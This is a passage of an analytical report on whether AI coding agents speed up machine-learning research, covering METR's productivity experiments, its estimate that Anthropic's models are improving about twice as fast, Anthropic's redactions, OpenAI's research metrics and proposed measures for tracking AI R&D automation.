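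The exact figure is not very reliable, because the study had only five participants, all of whom helped to run it. Nadgir and colleagues also had no independent way to check whether the reproduced results were correct. The task also suits agents unusually well. The best agent scored 100% on the team's benchmark for this kind of work, and the participants found agents most useful for installing software and running code. If such work takes up 10% of a project, doing it 2.11 times as fast speeds up the whole project by only about 6%.

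A person who reproduces a paper by hand may also learn more about how its method works. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with students, found that coding agents raised their productivity but harmed their understanding of the code. Poorer understanding could matter more in research than in much software work, because researchers have to explain why a method works and decide what to try next.

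The second experiment, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

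This design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's earlier experiment, because everyone gets to use AI. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task also had a clear score, the script's running time, and agents can be expected to do better on such tasks than on open-ended research, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

A better model may not bring the same benefit in developers' everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports the finding in its title, and argues that studies with assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their jobs. The two results are compatible. A better model could halve the time one task takes, but a person who then has to wait for reviews or do other work that AI doesn't speed up might not finish more in a month.

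### What carries over to researchers

Apart from these two small experiments, most of the evidence concerns software developers. METR's survey includes many researchers and academics, but they reported their own impressions. How well the other findings apply to machine learning researchers depends on the finding and on where the researchers work.

People are probably overconfident about AI when they judge other people's work as well as their own. The machine learning experts who made forecasts for METR's first experiment were predicting the developers' results, and they overestimated AI by more than the developers did.

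The slowdown itself is less likely to apply to a student, who usually works with a small, recent script rather than a million lines of code that a large team has maintained for ten years. Staff at a frontier lab are more like METR's developers, since they often work in very large code bases that they know well. But they have much better models than anyone had in early 2025.

Frontier labs check code in a similar way to the 718 firms, and Anthropic has also reported a review bottleneck. A student may have no reviewer, which removes the delay but means a mistake in an agent's code can end up in a published result. A careful student would have to check the code themselves, which would use up some of the time saved.

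### What a person's use of an agent shows

In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger value gains. This doesn't show that using AI more would raise someone's output, because people whose work suits AI have more reason to use it, and heavy users may be inclined to think well of it. The median respondent would also have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of their staff's work and partly because the answers varied widely.

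Daily use of an agent is therefore good evidence that someone likes working with it. With 2026 models, it is probably also evidence that they get somewhat more done, but it is a poor guide to how much more. Everyone in METR's pilot used AI on the same task, so an uptake survey would have counted them all as users, but those with the newer model took a little over half as long to reach the same result.

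## Are the labs that use agents most improving their models faster?

Anthropic is probably improving its models faster than it did before its staff relied on agents, and OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments. The most direct evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment, which concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for this conclusion from the public.

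### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

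Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR didn't ask to try these models itself. Each model was dated by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that a model the public never saw could still count toward the trend.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including the newest, unreleased models raised the estimated pace of improvement from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. These models make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more likely. The results from public models alone could also be explained by one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in pace otherwise.

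### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one number per model using item response theory, a method that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. In a common form of this method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

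> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one that is a point better scores 73%. Given enough scores, a program can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, even if no model has taken every test.

METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score so high that further improvement hardly shows. A model five points above a benchmark's difficulty, for example, already scores 99.3%. According to the companion page *Epoch AI*, the scores in Anthropic's index aren't directly comparable with the ones Epoch AI publishes, because the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

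METR compared the index's rise since October 2025 with its rise from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

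At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models.

Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. A capability scale has no natural unit, and the farther apart the hardest benchmarks are placed on it, the more progress a model makes by moving from one to the next. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to many of the other figures.

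METR gives two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison between them misleading.

A slow period before October 2025 would also inflate the result. For example, if Anthropic's index rose 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year afterwards, the measured acceleration would be 1.9. But if its normal pace was 13.6 points a year, the acceleration over that pace would be only 1.4.

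METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks with gradable results, and METR says the link to broader real-world abilities is uncertain. Some reports have left out this restriction, including AP (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. One reason is that Anthropic's training compute had not grown faster than before, so larger training runs could not explain why its models were improving faster. METR thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI was the main cause by October 2026.

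The interviews provided some evidence that AI contributed to the speedup. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and METR calls its own 80% figure substantially uncertain.

Most of METR's reasoning about the cause is not public. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was responsible. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

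If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and a fifth of that (0.18) comes from causes other than AI. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.61. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates. Its last column gives the researcher uplift that would produce AI's effect in the model described earlier, with Redwood Research's weights of 0.55 for researchers' work and 0.45 for compute.

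| Pace relative to the old one | Pace without AI | Factor due to AI | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.61 | 3.3 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.10 | 5.9 |

Estimates based on how much code Anthropic's staff merged put researcher uplift between about 1.5 and 3. METR's main estimate requires slightly more uplift than this, while the estimate of 1.4 requires an amount well within the range. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, especially since the code figures are from the second quarter of 2026 and the models have improved since then.

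Cotra argues for a much higher uplift, perhaps 10. Cotra starts by supposing that AI doubles the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, so they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If finding them depends equally on researchers' work and compute, the uplift must be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Cotra then raises the figure because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work.

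This calculation attributes more of the acceleration to AI than METR's 80% does, and squaring makes any error in the first step much larger. Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the average from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Given how much people in experiments have overestimated AI's help, the polls add little support for an uplift of 10.

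### Other possible causes

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports METR's conclusion about training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that most of the recent growth in models' capabilities has come from better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

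But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab could keep the growth of its final training runs steady while giving its researchers many more processors for experiments, and its models would improve faster even if agents contributed nothing. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli also relies on growth in experimental compute to argue that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

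A new training method can also speed up progress for a while. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A lab that uses 1% of its training compute for this can increase the amount tenfold by shifting another 9% to it. Once the share reaches 50%, shifting compute can at most double it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute.

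METR could look into this, since Anthropic gave it data on training compute for each kind of training. But METR's public report doesn't break down the acceleration by stage, so outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removal. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

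Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

The redactions matter most for claims about the future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can check the arithmetic behind the 1.9 figure more easily than the 80% figure or the outlook for next year.

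METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future by criticizing redactions. It criticized them anyway, which is some reason to trust its account of what it saw.

### Anthropic's own estimate

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. It also said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says this rating was less confident than before because models had saturated the best tests of whether they could do such research.

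The private version METR read was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

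Anthropic's statement and METR's main estimate are compatible because Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the pace of model improvement with an earlier period. If METR is right about both the 1.9 and the 80%, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.6.

It matters whether the figure is just above or just below two because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

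METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's code, experiments and capability index

No outside group has published a similar assessment of OpenAI, so the evidence comes from the company itself. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. It also said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its second report on the subject, in November, lists three outputs: lines of code changed, research experiments, and a capability index called the OpenAI ECI.

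Only the index measures the models themselves. A lab can write more code or run more experiments without its models improving any faster. The extra code may be verbose or of little use, as the dispute over Anthropic's eightfold increase showed.

More experiments may simply mean more processors:

> number of experiments = total compute for experiments / average compute per experiment

OpenAI's compute grew significantly over this period. If it doubled and the number of experiments tripled, the average experiment would use a third less compute. Agents might have made these smaller experiments worth setting up, but small experiments can mislead. In the earlier Karpathy-style test, all six programs that agents had found using ten-minute runs did worse than the original in an hour-long run.

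OpenAI warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these counts do. The bottleneck can also shift from writing experiments to running them. Suppose a team can write two experiments a day and has enough processors to run four. If agents let it write ten a day, it will run twice as many as before, but better agents won't increase that number until the team gets more processors. OpenAI nevertheless says the figures fit many employees' impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

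### Does the timing fit?

The timing suggests that agents are more likely to have contributed to Anthropic's recent progress than to have started the speedup. Code per person at Anthropic was steady from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began running code instead of just suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked by themselves for longer. The index started rising faster around October 2025, after agents arrived but before most of the growth in their use. In February 2026, four months into the faster period, Claude was still leading less than 1% of the company's research and development.

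Research also takes time to turn into a model. A model that employees could use in October 2025 came from work done earlier that year, when agents were new and much weaker. The heavy use of agents in the summer of 2026 may mainly affect models that did not exist when METR finished its assessment.

If agents were the only cause, the pace should have kept increasing all year as staff used them more. METR's main figure is an average for the whole period since October 2025, so it can't show whether this happened. METR attributes much of the faster pace at first to other factors, and the later pace to AI. That could be right, but only if the other factors faded at about the time agents became important. A simpler possibility is that some of those factors still contribute, in which case 80% is too high.

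Progress has also sped up before without much help from agents. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst quotes Epoch AI's finding that the leading models' rate of improvement on its index nearly doubled in 2024. Popst argues that this came at least 18 months before coding tools began to speed up researchers, and suggests that labs were scaling up methods they had previously spent little on. This doesn't show that the same thing happened in late 2025, since METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and so already includes much of the earlier speedup.

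### Why one or two companies can't settle it

Even a close match in timing would be weak evidence that agents caused a lab's speedup. If the speedup were equally likely to begin in any of the 12 quarters from 2024 to 2026, the chance of it beginning within one quarter of the main rise in agent use would be about one in four. A second lab with the same pattern would add less evidence than it seems to, because the leading labs buy similar chips, learn of the same methods and hire from each other.

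Better models could also lead to more agent use, rather than the reverse. Anthropic's researchers use Anthropic's models, so when the models improve for any reason, agents become more useful and researchers use them more. Uptake would then rise as the models improved, even if agents contributed nothing to the improvement.

The available studies compare a company with its own past, so they don't show whether labs that use agents more improve their models faster than labs that use them less. A useful comparison would include a frontier lab whose researchers use agents little, but there may not be one. Even OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare with each other because they report their agent use differently.

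### What data would be stronger

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measures for companies to track. They recommend using several together, because none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Six would help most with the question of whether agents speed up research:

| Measure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Number of researchers | How much hiring could explain |
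| How a company divides its compute | Whether researchers got more processors for experiments |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff | Whether the company is replacing labor with machines |
| How researchers spend their time | How large a part of the job agents could speed up |
| Staff surveys | How much people think AI helps |
| Randomized comparisons of people with and without AI | How much AI helps with particular tasks |

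Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively easy for companies to collect, while randomized comparisons take far more effort. Surveys are also easy, but they can produce poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey about Claude gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

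METR saw some of these data at Anthropic, including headcount and training compute. It had also planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could estimate headcount and compute from public sources. Compute may be hard to estimate accurately, since Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide the differences between companies that could show whether labs with more agent use improve faster.

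A lab with a new model could also run its own experiment by giving the model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and comparing how many useful results each group produced with the same compute. Like METR's pilot, this would compare two models without asking anyone to give up AI, but it would cover the teams' real work rather than a fixed research task. Code shared between the groups would hide some of the difference.
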